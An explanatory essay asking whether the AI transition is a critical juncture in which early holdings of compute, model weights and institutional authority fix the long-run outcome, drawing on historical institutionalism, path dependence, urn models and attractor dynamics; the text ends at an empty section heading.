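# Critical junctures in the AI transition: whether early holdings of power decide the long-run outcome

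## What a critical juncture is, and why the idea is applied to AI

A critical juncture is a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect how an institution turns out in the long run. The term belongs to historical institutionalism, a school of political science that explains present institutions by the timing and order of past events. Its members often describe institutional history as long periods of stability separated by brief openings for change, and hold that a choice made during an opening can shape a country's parties, courts or form of government for generations.

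Some writers now make a similar claim about artificial intelligence. The AI transition is the period in which AI systems go from being tools under human direction to matching or exceeding human experts in most work. If it contains a critical juncture, whoever holds the hardware, the trained models and the legal authority over them at that time may decide which arrangement the world settles into. Whether this is right depends partly on facts about AI and partly on the meaning of "critical juncture", which political scientists have defined in different ways.

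### From party systems to a general definition

Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan brought the idea into comparative politics in 1967. To explain why Western European countries had such different sets of parties, they pointed to three "crucial junctures" in each nation's past: the Reformation, the building of the nation state and the Industrial Revolution. These upheavals set church against state, for example, or workers against owners, and parties formed along these lines of conflict, which Lipset and Rokkan called cleavages. Many of the parties of the 1960s were older than most of their voters, and Lipset and Rokkan's best-known claim, quoted in *Party systems and voter alignments* (2017), is that the party systems of that decade still reflected the cleavages of the 1920s, with few exceptions.

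Political scientists call this the freezing hypothesis, but party systems did not stay frozen. In *How does the education cleavage stack up against classic cleavages*, Hooghe and Marks (2024) treat the belief in frozen party systems as a mistake that later became plain. Hooghe and Marks (2018) had suggested that immigration, integration and trade may have opened a new juncture for Europe's parties, no less consequential than the old ones. So in the case that started this literature, the legacy lasted some decades and then began to weaken. Claims about AI often cover much longer periods, from "generations" to "indefinitely", and the freezing hypothesis supports only claims about shorter ones.

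Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier turned the idea into a research programme in 1991. They compared eight Latin American countries when each had to bring mass labour into politics. The state led this process in some countries and a political party led it in others, and the Colliers linked these routes to the kinds of regime that followed. They defined a critical juncture as a period of significant change that takes different forms in different countries and is hypothesised to leave different legacies. Their junctures lasted between nine and twenty-three years. They also tied the idea to path dependence, a process in which earlier steps change the probability of later ones, so its history affects its outcome. Capoccia, in the handbook chapter *Critical Junctures*, regards this link as the crucial advance on Lipset and Rokkan, because it offered reasons why a distant decision might still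 have effects. It also led scholars to study the options open at the time as well as the one chosen.

Scholars did not settle how much freedom people have during a critical juncture. The Colliers accepted that people have considerable discretion in some junctures, while in others earlier circumstances almost determine the choice. James Mahoney, who studied Central America, put more weight on deliberate choice between alternatives and on how hard it becomes to reverse the choice.

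In *The Study of Critical Junctures*, published in April 2007, Capoccia and Kelemen complained that dozens of studies used the term "critical juncture" casually, as a convenient starting point for a story about stability. They defined it as a relatively short period with a "substantially heightened probability" that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest, and this has since become a standard definition. It depends mostly on two comparisons, "relatively short" and "substantially heightened".

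### What the definition requires

"Relatively short" means short compared with the legacy the juncture leaves. A decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for an outcome one year later. The absolute length matters too, because the longer an opening lasts, the more likely it is that old constraints return or new ones form. Capoccia and Kelemen's model case is January 1933 in Germany, a one-month juncture followed by twelve years of Nazi rule. They draw on the historian Henry Ashby Turner, who argued that a return to full democracy was already out of reach, but that a military regime was still possible and about a dozen men were free to choose.

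They also propose a score for how critical a juncture was. In slightly simplified notation:

$$C = \frac{P_1 - P_0}{1 - \ln P_1} \times \ln\left(\frac{T_{\text{after}}}{T_{\text{juncture}}}\right)$$

$P_0$ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and $P_1$ is its probability afterwards. $T_{\text{juncture}}$ is the length of the juncture, and $T_{\text{after}}$ is the time from its end to the outcome. The first factor is larger when the probability rises more and when it ends closer to certainty. The second is larger when $T_{\text{after}}$ is longer relative to $T_{\text{juncture}}$. If the juncture is longer than the time that follows it, the logarithm is negative and the period does not count as a critical juncture.

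Capoccia and Kelemen offer this as an aid to thought and do not want historians to calculate scores for real cases. Invented numbers still show how the parts trade off. Suppose a ten-year juncture raises the probability of some arrangement from 0.1 to 0.6, and the outcome comes a century later. The score is about 0.76. If the outcome comes a million years later, the score rises to about 3.8, which is five times as much for ten thousand times the wait. Now keep the million years but let the juncture move the probability only from 0.50 to 0.51. The score falls to about 0.07. A claim that AI will fix the far future therefore gains little criticalness from the far future itself. It needs a large jump in probability. (The score measures how much the period's choices changed the odds. Someone who cares greatly about the far future could reasonably care about a one-point change as well.)

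The other qualifier, "heightened probability", means that choices matter more during the juncture than before or after it. An event can be important without meeting this condition. Capoccia and Kelemen illustrate the difference with two steps by which the treaties behind the European Union came to work like a constitution. The first was Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which let national courts refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. A low-level German customs official had suggested it, the governments did not foresee its effects, and it could easily have been left out of the treaty. It brought the Court a steady flow of cases that the Court used to build its power. The second step came in 1963 and 1964, when the Court ruled that European law gives individuals rights they can use in national courts and overrides conflicting national law. These rulings were central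 to the later system, but Capoccia and Kelemen doubt that they mark a critical juncture. The Court had the same motive and plenty of cases in other years, so it might well have made the rulings later, and acceptance across the Union took until 1979.

The same test applies to AI. If one developer makes a decision that a rival would have made a few months later, the decision resembles the rulings of 1963 and 1964, however large its effects. Capoccia and Kelemen distinguish junctures from tipping points on similar grounds. At a tipping point, a cause that has been building steadily crosses a threshold. The crossing may be dramatic, but it need not involve a short period in which choices matter more than usual.

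A critical juncture is also always a juncture for a particular unit, and Capoccia and Kelemen insist that the analyst name it. The unit may be a single organisation, a policy, a party system or a whole regime. A period that remakes a country's parties may leave its form of government alone, and an institution can face a juncture while everything around it is calm. AI may likewise be a juncture for one unit and not for others. A software firm may face one over how it organises work while the state that taxes it carries on as before. A state may face one over whom it lets run powerful systems, and its choice may not change the balance among states. The world order could open up to change while most firms and ministries keep their routines. The claim that AI is a critical juncture is therefore incomplete without a named unit, and evidence about one unit does not carry over to another.

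A critical juncture can end without change, because its defining feature is that several outcomes were open, and the old arrangement can be one of them. If people proposed a change, nearly made it and then rejected it, their choices still decided the outcome. If junctures were defined by change, researchers would also have only cases where something changed, and nothing to compare them to. For AI, this means that a return to something like today's distribution of power would not prove that no juncture had occurred.

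### Compute, model weights and institutional authority

In politics, a few powerful people usually make the lasting choices during a critical juncture. Economists who study path dependence, by contrast, often describe the early phase as a run of small accidents. In one illustration by the economist Brian Arthur, drivers on an island with new cars end up on the left or the right because of chance events such as dogs in the road. Capoccia and Kelemen respond that in Europe, Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests then carried it to Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Poland and elsewhere. An account of a juncture therefore has to explain where the power of those who choose comes from. In the AI transition, the most likely sources are compute, model weights and institutional authority.

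Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Training the most advanced models takes large numbers of expensive specialised chips, which keeps most countries from doing it. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, put the combined share of the United States and China at over 80 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance. This figure is by country and does not show how the computing power is divided among firms and agencies within each.

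Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model. Weights start out where the model is trained, and Nagar and Eaves place most large-scale AI development in the same two countries. But weights are far easier to copy than a data centre, so they could become less concentrated while compute remains as concentrated as before.

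Institutional authority is the recognised right to make decisions, such as whether to license, inspect, deploy or stop an AI system. It can matter a great deal early on. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, recalls that the internet began in 1969 as ARPANET, a project of the US Defense Department. For two decades a defence agency set the research agenda and federal agencies defined the protocols, while private firms worked within that framework. Authority over AI is much more scattered than the hardware. Each state is building its own institutions: the United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI, and the United Kingdom set up an institute to test AI systems. There is little authority above the states, and Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) starts from the premise that international governance of AI is at risk of failure.

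### The argument in five premises

The claim that early holdings decide the long-run outcome is really several claims, and they can fail separately:

1. The AI transition contains a period in which choices count unusually much for the long-run outcome.
2. Holdings of compute, weights and authority decide whose choices count during that period.
3. More than one long-run arrangement is stable, so the world could settle into any of several.
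4. The world is near enough to a boundary between such arrangements that a feasible reallocation of those holdings could change which one it ends up in.
5. Once the world has settled into an arrangement, that arrangement sustains itself.

The last three can be pictured as a ball on hilly ground. The ball can come to rest in more than one valley, a push matters if the ball is near the ridge between two of them, and after that the slopes keep it where it is. If there is only one valley, early holdings affect the route and perhaps the speed, but not the destination. If the ball is already deep in a valley, nobody can push it hard enough to get it out. If the valleys fill in over time, the legacy fades, as it did for Europe's frozen parties.

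The argument needs all five premises, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. Weaker conclusions need fewer premises. Without the fifth, for example, early holdings could still matter a great deal for several decades.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, comes closest to stating the whole chain. It argues against the view that the effects of present actions fade over the very long run, with human extinction as the only exception. MacAskill assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, is reasonably likely within our lifetimes and will set off explosive technological growth. Developments that might otherwise take far longer would then happen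 within years or decades, and society could move quite suddenly from an open future to one whose course seems clear. The values of those who first gain power during the transition could shape everything after it, because new technology would let them live indefinitely, design their successors or set AI systems to enforce a constitution.

MacAskill argues that during such rapid growth, even a small lead for one country or coalition could soon become decisive. If no one wins outright, defence might become so much easier than attack that each party keeps what it started with, so the initial allocation would still matter. He also suggests that rulers who can secure ten years in power could use them to secure twenty more, and so on.

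He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or disempowerment by AI. That is a large effect for one century, though it leaves most of the variance unresolved. His estimate relies heavily on the assumption of explosive growth. If AI progress takes effect slowly, there is no obvious way for a small lead to become decisive, and rulers have to wait longer for the tools that would entrench them.

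He sets three conditions for the effects he is looking for: they could easily have failed to occur, they last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and they predictably change the expected value of the future. Historical institutionalists would recognise the first two as contingency and legacy, but their definition has no counterpart to the third. Article 177 qualified as a critical juncture even though the governments that signed it had no idea where it would lead. So the AI transition could also be a critical juncture without anybody in it knowing where each choice leads.

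Nagar and Eaves, writing in the online magazine *Lawfare* in May 2026, take the term "critical juncture" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Acemoglu and Robinson use it for a major event that disrupts the existing balance of power in a nation and magnifies small differences between societies. Their standard example is the Black Death, which killed 30 to 50 percent of Europe's population in the fourteenth century and made labour scarce. Lords in Eastern Europe had the power to hold wages down and used it, and serfdom grew stronger there, while feudalism weakened in the West, where lords lacked that power. Nagar and Eaves expect AI to act as a similar shock because it affects many sectors, it moves faster than law, access to it is very unequal, and governments disagree about what it is. They propose as a general rule that the faster capabilities grow and the more concentrated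 they are, the further institutions around the world will diverge.

This gives some support to the first two premises, but for countries rather than the world as a whole. Nagar and Eaves ask how national institutions will grow apart, and that can go on for a long time without the world settling into any one outcome. Their definition also puts more weight on what was in place before the shock, while Capoccia and Kelemen emphasize the choices made during it. Nagar and Eaves's definition therefore implies that a government should worry most about the institutions it brings into the transition, while Capoccia and Kelemen's implies that it should worry most about who is in a position to make decisions once the transition begins.

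Nagar and Eaves note that little work treats AI as a critical juncture. Some related work exists. In TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Digital Pathways* (2026), Çınkara applies to AI governance the historical sociology of Barrington Moore, who traced democracy, fascism and communism to different kinds of revolution. The Chatham House research paper explores how a crisis could bring about global coordination that now looks close to impossible. Such a crisis would in effect be a critical juncture, though the paper does not call it one. Few have set out the full argument in the terms of historical institutionalism, with a named unit, a legacy to measure the period against and a comparison with the years before and after.

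One reason may be that the school's favourite method does not fit the largest version of the claim. Capoccia and Kelemen recommend comparing similar junctures in different countries, because one country sometimes took a path that another could have taken. France, for example, can serve as a rough stand-in for a Germany that chose differently. There is no second world order to compare with ours, so anyone testing the five premises at that scale has to use models and smaller historical cases, and argue each time that the case is similar enough.

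## Path dependence: how early choices bind later ones

The world will settle into a lasting arrangement only if something makes that arrangement hard to leave. Historical institutionalists usually cite path dependence as the reason. Earlier steps change the odds of later ones in nearly every political process, but it is much harder to show that they also change where the process ends.

### History, inertia and path dependence

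Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) separates a broad use of "path dependence" from a narrow one. In the broad use, the term means only that earlier events affect later ones. A group that has organised 40 percent of its potential members is in a different position if it has fallen from 100 percent than if it has risen from 10. This is true, but it does not show whether the group can change course. Even *Typing Errors* (1996), a Reason magazine article attacking the path dependence literature, accepts that the past influences the future. It objects to the stronger claim that people get stuck with choices that no longer suit them.

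In the narrow sense of path dependence, which Pierson adopts, each step in one direction makes another step the same way more likely, because switching to a once plausible alternative keeps getting harder. He borrows an image from the political scientist Margaret Levi, in which a climber can clamber from one branch of a tree to another but tends to follow the branch she started on.

Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, points out that history can affect every step of a process without affecting its long-run pattern. In early Stuart England, men took turns in elected office, so who held a seat in one term depended on who had held it before, but over many terms each eligible man held it about equally often. Page calls this outcome dependence. In what he calls equilibrium dependence, the long-run pattern itself depends on the past. The claim that early holdings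 of power decide the long-run outcome requires equilibrium dependence.

The ergodic theorem, a result in probability theory, shows how hard it is for an early choice to decide the long-run outcome. Suppose a system has a finite number of states, the chances of moving between them never change, and it can get from any state to any other, however unlikely the route. Then the long-run pattern is the same wherever the system started. For example, suppose an invented world has two arrangements, A and B, and a 1 percent chance each year of switching from one to the other. If it starts in A, it has a 57 percent chance of being in A a century later, and almost exactly a 50 percent chance after three centuries. If the yearly chance of switching is 0.1 percent, the chance of being in A is 91 percent after a century but 51 percent after two thousand years.

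This is inertia. The arrangement lasts because change is rare, and the effect of the early choice fades at a steady rate. If the yearly chance of leaving A instead starts at 1 percent and halves every decade, because people adapt to A and have more to lose by giving it up, the chance that the world ever leaves A is only about 18 percent. The theorem no longer applies, because the chances of moving change over time. Since inertia can also make an arrangement last, a long life is weak evidence of path dependence. Better evidence would show that leaving became harder with time, and that a rival arrangement would have become hard to leave too.

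### Why leaving gets harder

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, built a model of how this can happen in a market, and later published the argument as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time. Half the buyers are of a type, R, that naturally prefers A, and the other half, S, naturally prefer B. Each technology improves as more people adopt it, so a buyer weighs a natural preference against the number of earlier adopters. An R-buyer gives up A and chooses B when

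$$n_B - n_A > \frac{a_R - b_R}{r}$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of adopters so far, $a_R$ and $b_R$ are an R-buyer's payoffs from A and B before anyone has adopted them, and $r$ is the gain from each additional adopter. The same rule holds for S-buyers with A and B swapped.

Suppose each type of buyer values its preferred technology 2 units more than the other, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. While neither technology leads by more than 20 adopters, everyone follows their own preference, and the lead depends on the order in which buyers happen to arrive. Once the lead reaches 21, every later buyer chooses the leader. On average this takes 441 buyers. If the preference were worth only 1 unit, a lead of 11 would be enough and the average would fall to 121. The outcome therefore stays open for a much shorter time when people care less about the options themselves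 and more about following others. An observer who knows all the payoffs can calculate each technology's odds of winning, but cannot predict which one will win.

Arthur also used the model to explain why late intervention fails. When A's lead has just reached 21, an S-buyer gains only 0.1 by choosing A over B, so a very small subsidy would bring her back to B. A hundred buyers later the gain is 10.1, and the subsidy would have to be about a hundred times as large. He warned governments that want to keep two rivals alive, such as road and rail, that the balance is hard to strike. A small subsidy to the one that has fallen behind does nothing, and a large one may drive out the leader.

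The result depends on returns that keep rising. Arthur noted that both technologies can share the market if the gains from further adoption run out. If each technology becomes more expensive as it spreads, as hydroelectric power does once the good dam sites are taken, the order of arrival has no lasting effect on market shares.

Arthur named four sources of increasing returns, and Pierson finds versions of all of them in politics. Large set-up costs make it worthwhile to keep using what one has already built. People and organisations learn by doing. Coordination makes an option more valuable when others choose it too. *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway, which gains from using the same gauge as the lines it connects with. Expectations can be self-fulfilling, because people back the option they think will win. A leading AI developer plausibly benefits from all four, since it has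 data centres, experience from earlier training runs, customers who have built software around its models and investors who expect it to stay ahead.

Pierson argues that past investment in an institution can make it rational to stay, even though economists teach that unrecoverable costs should not affect present choices. The skills, relationships and organisations built around the institution continue to yield benefits, and anyone who leaves loses those benefits and has to invest in replacing them.

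### The keyboard dispute

The standard example of such a trap is the typewriter keyboard. Early typewriters often had their keys in alphabetical order. In Arthur's account, Christopher Sholes found in 1873 that this made his machine jam, so he rearranged the keys to make the typing bars come up from different directions, and the top row began with QWERTY. The Remington sewing-machine factory made about a thousand of these machines. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it.

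David (1985) introduced the QWERTY story to economists in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. AcaWiki's summary of the article lists his three conditions for lock-in: technical interrelatedness (a typist's skill and an office's machines have to match), economies of scale (a layout becomes cheaper to support as more people use it) and quasi-irreversibility (retraining is expensive).

Both economists thought that the market had settled on an inferior layout. In 1932 August Dvorak had invented a rival that was reportedly 35 percent faster, according to Arthur. In a US Navy test, it reportedly raised output by about 74 percent (Library of Congress, 2023). Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reexamined the typing experiments in *The Fable of the Keys* and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. In the Navy test, the two groups of typists were not comparable. The testers also measured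 the Dvorak group's improvement from its first day to its last, but the QWERTY group's from the average of its first four days to the average of its last four, which hides part of any improvement. Dvorak was himself a Navy commander responsible for speeding up production. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put his layout ahead by only 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent. The US government ran its own experiment in 1956 and kept QWERTY.

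The size of the gain determines whether anyone should have switched. Suppose a typist works 1,000 hours a year and loses 100 hours of work by retraining. If she then types 5 percent faster, she recovers the time in about two years. If she types 74 percent faster, she recovers it in about three months. Most large employers would have paid for the retraining in that case, so the survival of QWERTY is a reason to doubt the large figures.

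Liebowitz and Margolis seriously weaken the claim that QWERTY was a bad choice that nobody could undo, but they leave open whether an early choice decided the layout. If several layouts are about equally good, the order in which they reached typists and schools explains QWERTY's position better than merit does. The argument about AI depends only on this weaker point. One country's hold on most of the world's compute could last without being inefficient, and people could still care very much which country it is.

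Liebowitz and Margolis later argued more generally that avoidable mistakes of this kind are rare, because patents and capital markets let investors profit from backing the better option early. Pierson thinks this has considerable merit for firms choosing technologies, but notes that nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital to collect the gains from building one. David, in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, added that the critics had also misjudged what path dependence implies for policy. If Pierson is right, Liebowitz and Margolis's objection is stronger for compute and model weights, where a rival can make money from a better chip or model, than for institutional authority.

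### Power and reaction

People with institutional authority can use the rules they impose on others to gain more power, including the power to write the next set of rules. Pierson treats this as a source of path dependence distinct from those Arthur studied, and he expects it to turn small differences in political resources into large ones. After a while the weaker side may stop resisting because it expects to lose. Researchers will then find little open conflict where power is most unequal.

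Pierson gives several reasons why correction is slower in politics than in markets. Unlike a firm, a badly run ministry seldom has competitors that can take its customers. Politicians often care more about the next election than about distant effects, and most political institutions make the status quo hard to change. He cites Theda Skocpol's study of large American voluntary associations, which followed groups that had at some time enrolled more than 1 percent of the population (half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least five decades, and ten were still above it a century or more after their founding. That is impressive persistence, but the other 30 had dropped below the mark, and the sample includes only groups that became very large.

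Early events can also constrain later choices by setting off a chain of reactions. In a 2000 article quoted in *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), James Mahoney distinguishes self-reinforcing sequences, in which a pattern reproduces itself, from reactive sequences, which are chains of causally connected events. The last event in such a chain may look nothing like the first. Page retells a case from the political scientist Jacob Hacker. President Roosevelt won public pensions in the 1930s but not national health care. During the Second World War, wage controls stopped American firms from raising pay but let them improve benefits, so some offered health insurance. Workers and unions came to expect it, and insurers built their business around employers rather than individuals. Employer insurance continued after the wage controls ended.

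Mahoney reserves the term path dependence for sequences that start with a contingent event, meaning one that earlier conditions do not explain, and then unfold almost deterministically. The definition used here is looser and requires only that the odds change permanently. But his account of reactive sequences, in which each event is a response to the one before, reveals a gap in the argument about AI, which is that early holdings of power can shape the long-run outcome without favouring the holder. For example, a state that denies advanced chips to a rival may push the rival into building its own chip industry, which would leave the first state worse off.

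### How quickly an urn settles

Pierson and Page both use a model called the Pólya urn to show how early events can fix a result. An urn holds red and black balls. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with one more ball of the same colour, and repeats. A run of red draws can change the mixture a great deal early on, but each later ball makes little difference, and the share of red settles at some value.

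The model is simple enough to work out how fast this happens. Let the urn hold $N$ balls, with a share $p$ of red. The chance of adding a red ball is also $p$, so on average the next draw leaves the share where it is. Its variance, which measures how far the share is likely to move, is $p(1-p)/(N+1)^2$. Adding up the variances of all future draws gives the variance of the final share:

$$\text{Var}(\text{final share}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N+1}$$

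At the start $N$ equals $s$, the number of starting balls. After $n$ draws $N$ equals $s+n$, and $p$ has moved to some new value. With each draw the average value of $p(1-p)$ shrinks by the factor $N(N+2)/(N+1)^2$. If one multiplies these factors together, nearly everything cancels, and the portion of the original variance that is still undecided, on average, is

$$\frac{s}{s+n}$$

The table applies this to three urns that each start with equal numbers of red and black balls. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far the final share typically ends up from one half.

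| Starting balls | Standard deviation of the final share | Variance settled after 18 draws | Draws needed to settle 90% | Share of red if all 18 draws are red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 90% | 18 | 95% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 47% | 180 | 74% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 15% | 900 | 58% |

The starting balls can stand for existing structure, such as established firms, alliances and laws, and the draws for events. With little structure, a few events decide most of the result, which could have been almost anything. With a lot of structure, the urn stays close to an even split even after eighteen events in a row that favour red. A critical juncture is then a period when there are effectively few starting balls. This fits Capoccia's account, in which the usual constraints on political action relax.

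"Settled" describes the average outcome, and individual outcomes can still differ from it. Suppose an urn that started with 2 balls holds 14 red and 6 black after 18 draws. The expected final share of red is 70 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and black still has about a 3 percent chance of ending up in the majority.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how long an opening lasts. The share of the variance still undecided equals the starting stock divided by the current stock, so half is settled when the stock has doubled and 90 percent when it has grown tenfold. Tenfold growth takes a little over three years if the stock doubles every year, and about 78 years if it grows 3 percent a year. If new holdings go to people in proportion to what they already hold, faster growth therefore shortens the period in which events can substantially change the outcome.

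An early lead may not reinforce itself. Page describes a balancing urn, in which each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, so the share of red tends to one half whatever the early draws were. States that band together against whichever of them is ahead would behave more like this. By contrast, Arthur's market ends up entirely with one technology or the other. Pierson suspects that a model with two possible endings is closer to many social processes than an urn that can settle at any share. This leaves open how many such endings the real world has and where the boundaries between them lie.

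The urn is often described as path dependent, but in Page's terms it is not, because the order of past draws has no effect on later ones. Three red balls followed by one black leave the same mixture as one black followed by three red, and the two sequences are equally likely. Timing matters only if someone can interfere. In an urn that starts with $s$ balls, a person who can choose the colour of a single ball and picks red instead of black on draw $k$ raises the expected final share of red by $1/(s+k)$. If the urn starts with 2 balls, this is 33 percentage points on the first draw and 5 on the eighteenth. If it starts with 100, it is about 1 point on the first draw.

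### Decisions larger than one ball

Every event in the urn has the same weight, one ball, so Capoccia and Kelemen's objection to stories of small accidents applies to it too. They also reject the idea that an open outcome must be random. They follow the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, for whom history studies "what happened in the context of what could have happened". In their view, researchers should identify the main decision-makers, the options they really had and how close they came to choosing differently. Arthur's idea of chance is closer to this than it looks, since he defined small events as those outside the observer's knowledge, which can include major decisions by a head of state.

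The urn model can represent a large decision by letting one person add many balls at once. Suppose the urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and someone adds 50 red. The expected final share of red rises from a half to two thirds. Chance alone would rarely move the share that far, since its standard deviation is only 5 percentage points. In an urn that starts with one ball of each colour, adding a single red ball raises the expected share by the same amount. Existing structure thus protects a society against small accidents, but much less against anyone whose holdings are large relative to that structure. Whether holders of compute, weights and authority are in that position depends on the relative size of their holdings, so a large absolute amount of computing power is not enough to establish it.

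People with authority can also change the rule of the process, which no sequence of single draws from an urn could do. A legislature that breaks up dominant firms, or a treaty that gives latecomers a share of the leader's computing power, turns an urn that reinforces early leads into something more like Page's balancing urn.

The objection applies to how a path begins, not to the mechanisms that keep people on it. In Capoccia's account, decisions made during the juncture select a path-dependent institution, and other processes then reproduce it. Even a very powerful person's decision will outlast them only if others build on it or would lose too much by abandoning it, or if the people it put in charge can keep their positions.

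## Stable end states and the boundaries between them

In Arthur's market, the first technology to lead by 21 adopters wins every later buyer. Mathematicians have general terms for end states like this and for the boundaries between them. The terms come from the study of dynamical systems, which change over time according to fixed rules.

An attractor is a state, or a small set of states, to which a system returns after small disturbances. If the system is pictured as a ball on hilly ground, each valley floor is an attractor. Morr, Kuehn and Datseris (2025), in *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems*, also count cycles that repeat indefinitely and chaotic attractors, on which a system keeps moving without ever repeating itself. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) describes a cycle in a game between AI developers and users. Users who act on media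 reports keep careless developers in check. Once most developers behave well, users who trust everyone become more common, careless developers return to exploit them, and users who follow the media become common again. With the same parameters, other starting mixtures of developer and user behavior seem to end with every developer behaving carelessly.

A basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which a system moves to the same attractor, like a river catchment where every raindrop runs to the same sea. The basin boundary is the edge of that set, like the watershed between two catchments. Moving a raindrop's landing point by a metre on the ridge can change which sea it reaches, but moving it fifty kilometres within the same valley does not.

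### What sensitivity means

These terms define the argument's fourth premise, closeness to a boundary, exactly. The end state is sensitive to the starting allocation if at least one feasible reallocation would change it, where "feasible" means that some actor could carry it out with the means and time available. The end state is not sensitive to a transfer of chips that only delays the same arrangement by five years. Nor is it sensitive if nobody could make the only transfer that would change it.

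Morr and colleagues define a closely related quantity, the minimal critical shock, which is the smallest disturbance that can push a system out of its attractor's basin. They measure it from the attractor because they want to know how well an established state withstands disturbances. For a world that has not yet settled into an arrangement, the relevant distance is from the present allocation to the boundary. The end state is sensitive when that distance is smaller than the largest feasible reallocation.

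Small changes also have large effects in chaotic systems, but for a different reason. Tiny differences keep growing, so two nearly identical starts soon follow quite different paths. Both paths can still stay on one attractor, in which case the long-run pattern is the same. In Page's terms, this is outcome dependence without equilibrium dependence. *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025) shows this in a mathematical model of linked nerve cells. Of 10,000 random starts, the large majority led to one chaotic attractor, but extremely small changes in the start could considerably alter the route to it.

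The same model also has a fractal boundary, where the basins interleave at every scale. If the boundary between long-run world arrangements were also fractal, a small reallocation of power could change the end state, but nobody could predict which one would result. Early holdings would still decide the outcome, but their holders could not use them to choose it.

An export ban, a licensing law or a much cheaper chip can move the boundary between end states without changing anyone's holdings, so the same holdings may then lead to a different end state. Evidence that a new law would change the outcome is therefore not evidence that the present distribution of compute matters, or vice versa.

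### One coalition's share

A very simple model makes these ideas precise. Let $x$ be one coalition's share of the resources that decide the contest, counted as if compute, model weights and authority could be added together. The share changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r\,x(1-x)(x-c)$$

where $r$ sets the speed and $c$ is the boundary. The factor $x$ is there because a coalition needs something to build on, and $1-x$ because it can only gain what others still hold. The last factor gives the direction. Above $c$ the share grows towards 1, and below $c$ it shrinks towards 0. Both of these are attractors. A coalition at exactly $c$ would stay there, but the slightest disturbance would send it one way or the other.

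Take $c = 0.5$ and $r = 1$ a year, and suppose that the largest feasible reallocation is 0.10, or ten percentage points. A coalition that starts at 0.52 is only two points above the boundary, so its rivals could change the end state by taking slightly more than two points from it. If they wait, the coalition pulls away. Once its share passes 0.60, taking ten points no longer brings it below 0.50, and the window closes. Solving the equation gives the length of the window for a start $x_0$ above the boundary and a largest feasible reallocation $\delta$:

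$$T = \frac{2}{r}\ln\frac{g(0.5+\delta)}{g(x_0)}, \qquad g(x) = \frac{(x-0.5)^2}{x(1-x)}$$

Here $g(0.52)$ is 0.0016 and $g(0.60)$ is 0.0417, which is 26 times as large. The logarithm of 26 is about 3.26, so the window closes after about 6.5 years, or about 1.6 years with $r = 4$.

A rougher formula works for any boundary and is easier to interpret. Close to the boundary, the gap $d = x_0 - c$ grows exponentially at the rate $rc(1-c)$, so

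$$T \approx \frac{1}{r\,c(1-c)}\ln\frac{\delta}{d}$$

In the example, the gap doubles about every 2.8 years and has to grow fivefold, from two points to ten, which takes 6.4 years. Doubling the speed halves the window, but the window depends only logarithmically on the starting gap and the gap to be reached. The table gives the window in years for $r = 1$.

| Starting share | Largest reallocation 0.05 | Largest reallocation 0.10 | Largest reallocation 0.20 |
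|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| 0.52 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 9.6 |
| 0.58 | none | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.70 | none | none | none |

Doubling the feasible reallocation from ten points to twenty lengthens the window for a coalition's rivals by only about three years. Starting twenty times closer to the boundary, at 0.501 instead of 0.52, makes the window less than three times as long.

The window also closes well before the outcome is visible. At 0.60 the coalition still looks like one of two serious contenders, and it needs another seven and a half years to reach 0.90. Its share rises by only half a percentage point a year at the beginning and by nearly five points a year at its fastest, when it holds about 0.79. Morr and colleagues note that in many systems the time to reach an attractor grows without limit as the starting point approaches the boundary. So in this model, intervention takes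 the least effort in the years when little seems to be happening. But shares also move slowly near an attractor, so an observer who sees only a steady distribution of power cannot tell whether it is near the boundary or near an attractor.

A coalition that starts at 0.70 ends up with everything whatever its rivals do, because the largest allowed reallocation, ten points, leaves it at 0.60, still above the boundary at 0.50. The model still has two end states, but only starts between 0.40 and 0.60, a fifth of the possible range, are sensitive to a reallocation of that size. The third premise, that several arrangements are stable, can therefore hold while the fourth fails.

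*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments on stable end states in 72 simulated economies of language-model agents. In three of the nine conditions, a control signal clearly outweighed the competing pull, and all 20 agents went to the signal's target in all eight runs of each condition. At the boundary between the two influences, identical set-ups reached different end states, and random variation early in a run could decide which. The agents were choosing goals in a small artificial economy, so the experiment is evidence for the general pattern but doesn't show where any real boundary lies.

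### What sets the boundary

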